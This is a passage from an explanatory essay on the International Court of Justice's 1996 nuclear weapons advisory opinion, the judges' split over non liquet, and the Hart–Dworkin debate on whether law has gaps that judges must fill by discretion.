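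### The nuclear weapons opinion

No international legislature can quickly fill gaps in the law, and international judges sometimes face questions on which states are deeply divided. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The court's answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), is the most disputed modern example of a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), a finding that the law does not settle the question.

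The judges voted thirteen to one to answer the question. They found unanimously that no rule specifically authorizes nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them comprehensively. They then considered humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians and unnecessary suffering among soldiers. Most of its principles are older than nuclear weapons, but the Court held that they apply to all weapons, including future ones. It concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate this law. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

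The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. The seven opponents disagreed about what the Court should have concluded instead. Three of them had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists. Vice-President Schwebel thought events had shown the threat or use of nuclear weapons to be lawful in extraordinary circumstances. He wrote that the Court would have done better to give no opinion than to announce that it had none on the most important question.

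*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996) argued that a *non liquet* had no place in the Court's case law. The Court had declined to answer questions before, but for reasons of propriety or procedure, never because the law was deficient. Higgins did not accept that it was deficient here, because self-defence is one of the best-developed areas of international law and judges exist to apply broad principles to particular situations. A conflict between principles did not excuse them either, since deciding which of two competing norms prevails is part of their job. She also criticized the majority for calling nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful without working through the rules on civilians and soldiers one by one, which in her view they had to do before they could know whether the law ran out.

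Judge Vereshchetin defended the majority on the ground that the General Assembly had asked for advice, not for a judgment in a dispute between states. In his view, a court in that position only has to state the law as it finds it, so it may not fill gaps and cannot be blamed for being inconclusive when the law is. His defence would be much weaker in a lawsuit, where one side has to win.

The judges also disagreed about what their silence meant. Judge Guillaume reasoned that states remain free to act as they think fit where the law gives them no guidance, so the Court had implicitly recognized a right to use nuclear weapons as a last resort. President Bedjaoui, who had cast the deciding vote, insisted that the opinion only recorded an uncertainty and did not open the way to calling such weapons lawful. Both were reading the same sentence, but they assumed different defaults. In criminal law,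 a defendant is acquitted if no statute covers the act, but international law has no equally settled default for weapons that no treaty mentions.

International law has a partial rule for cases that treaties do not cover. The Martens clause, which states first adopted in 1899, provides that people in war remain under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience in such cases. The International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. The clause counts against the assumption that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed, but judges still have to work out what the principle of humanity requires when a state faces destruction.

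Higgins saw a further danger in the wording. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but did not decide whether it might still be lawful in an extreme case. On her reading, this left open the possibility that a state could lawfully break humanitarian law to save itself, which not even the nuclear powers had claimed before the Court.

### Discretion or a right answer

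Higgins and Vereshchetin disagreed about whether the law really had no answer, an issue legal philosophers have long debated. In 1958 the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but he asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt, where the rule does not determine the result.

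In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the doubt. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting people drive there, but had not considered whether to give up some of that quiet so that children could enjoy electric toy cars. On this view, Holmes was right not to ask what Congress would have wanted, because Congress may not have had a view. A judge in such a case has to use her discretion, and her choice makes new law within narrow limits.

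Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his chair at Oxford, replied that law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the estate on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that judges who rely on such principles treat them as law that already binds them. In his view, when no rule settles a case, a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify the legal system as a whole. He thought that in a developed system these principles almost always favour one side, even if lawyers disagree about which and nobody can prove the answer.

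He also thought that Hart's account made decisions in hard cases unjust. If the judge creates the law, the loser is held liable for breaking a duty that did not exist when he acted. Hart answered in a postscript, published in 1994 after his death, that where the law is unsettled, people have no settled expectations for a ruling to disappoint. He also argued that principles can conflict or fail to cover a case, so they reduce judges' discretion without eliminating it.

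If Hart is right, a court that reports a gap in the law may be correct, and Vereshchetin's position is coherent. But finding a gap does not settle what the court should do next. Hart noted that a judge could disclaim jurisdiction or refer the point to the legislature, as Jeremy Bentham had once proposed. Hart thought limited law-making by judges was worth accepting to avoid the inconvenience of such referrals, and the French experience supports him. Article 1 of the Swiss Code almost instructs judges how to use the discretion he described.

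If Dworkin is right, a *non liquet* almost always denies someone a decision the law entitles them to. Higgins's dissent has much in common with this view. The argument is weaker for young or thinly developed bodies of law, where Dworkin accepted that ties are more likely. It also does not show that judges will find the right answer. Fourteen judges studied the nuclear question for months and disagreed. A legal system could therefore accept Dworkin's theory and still let a court ask another court for help.

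Dworkin also pointed out that vague words need not leave the law unsettled, because another rule may determine how to read them. Under Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, for example, judges must resolve doubtful cases in favour of the accused, so they must acquit whether or not they have discretion elsewhere. But they still have to decide whether a case is doubtful. The appeals court thought that McBoyle's aeroplane was a vehicle, while Holmes thought it impossible to read the statute that way.
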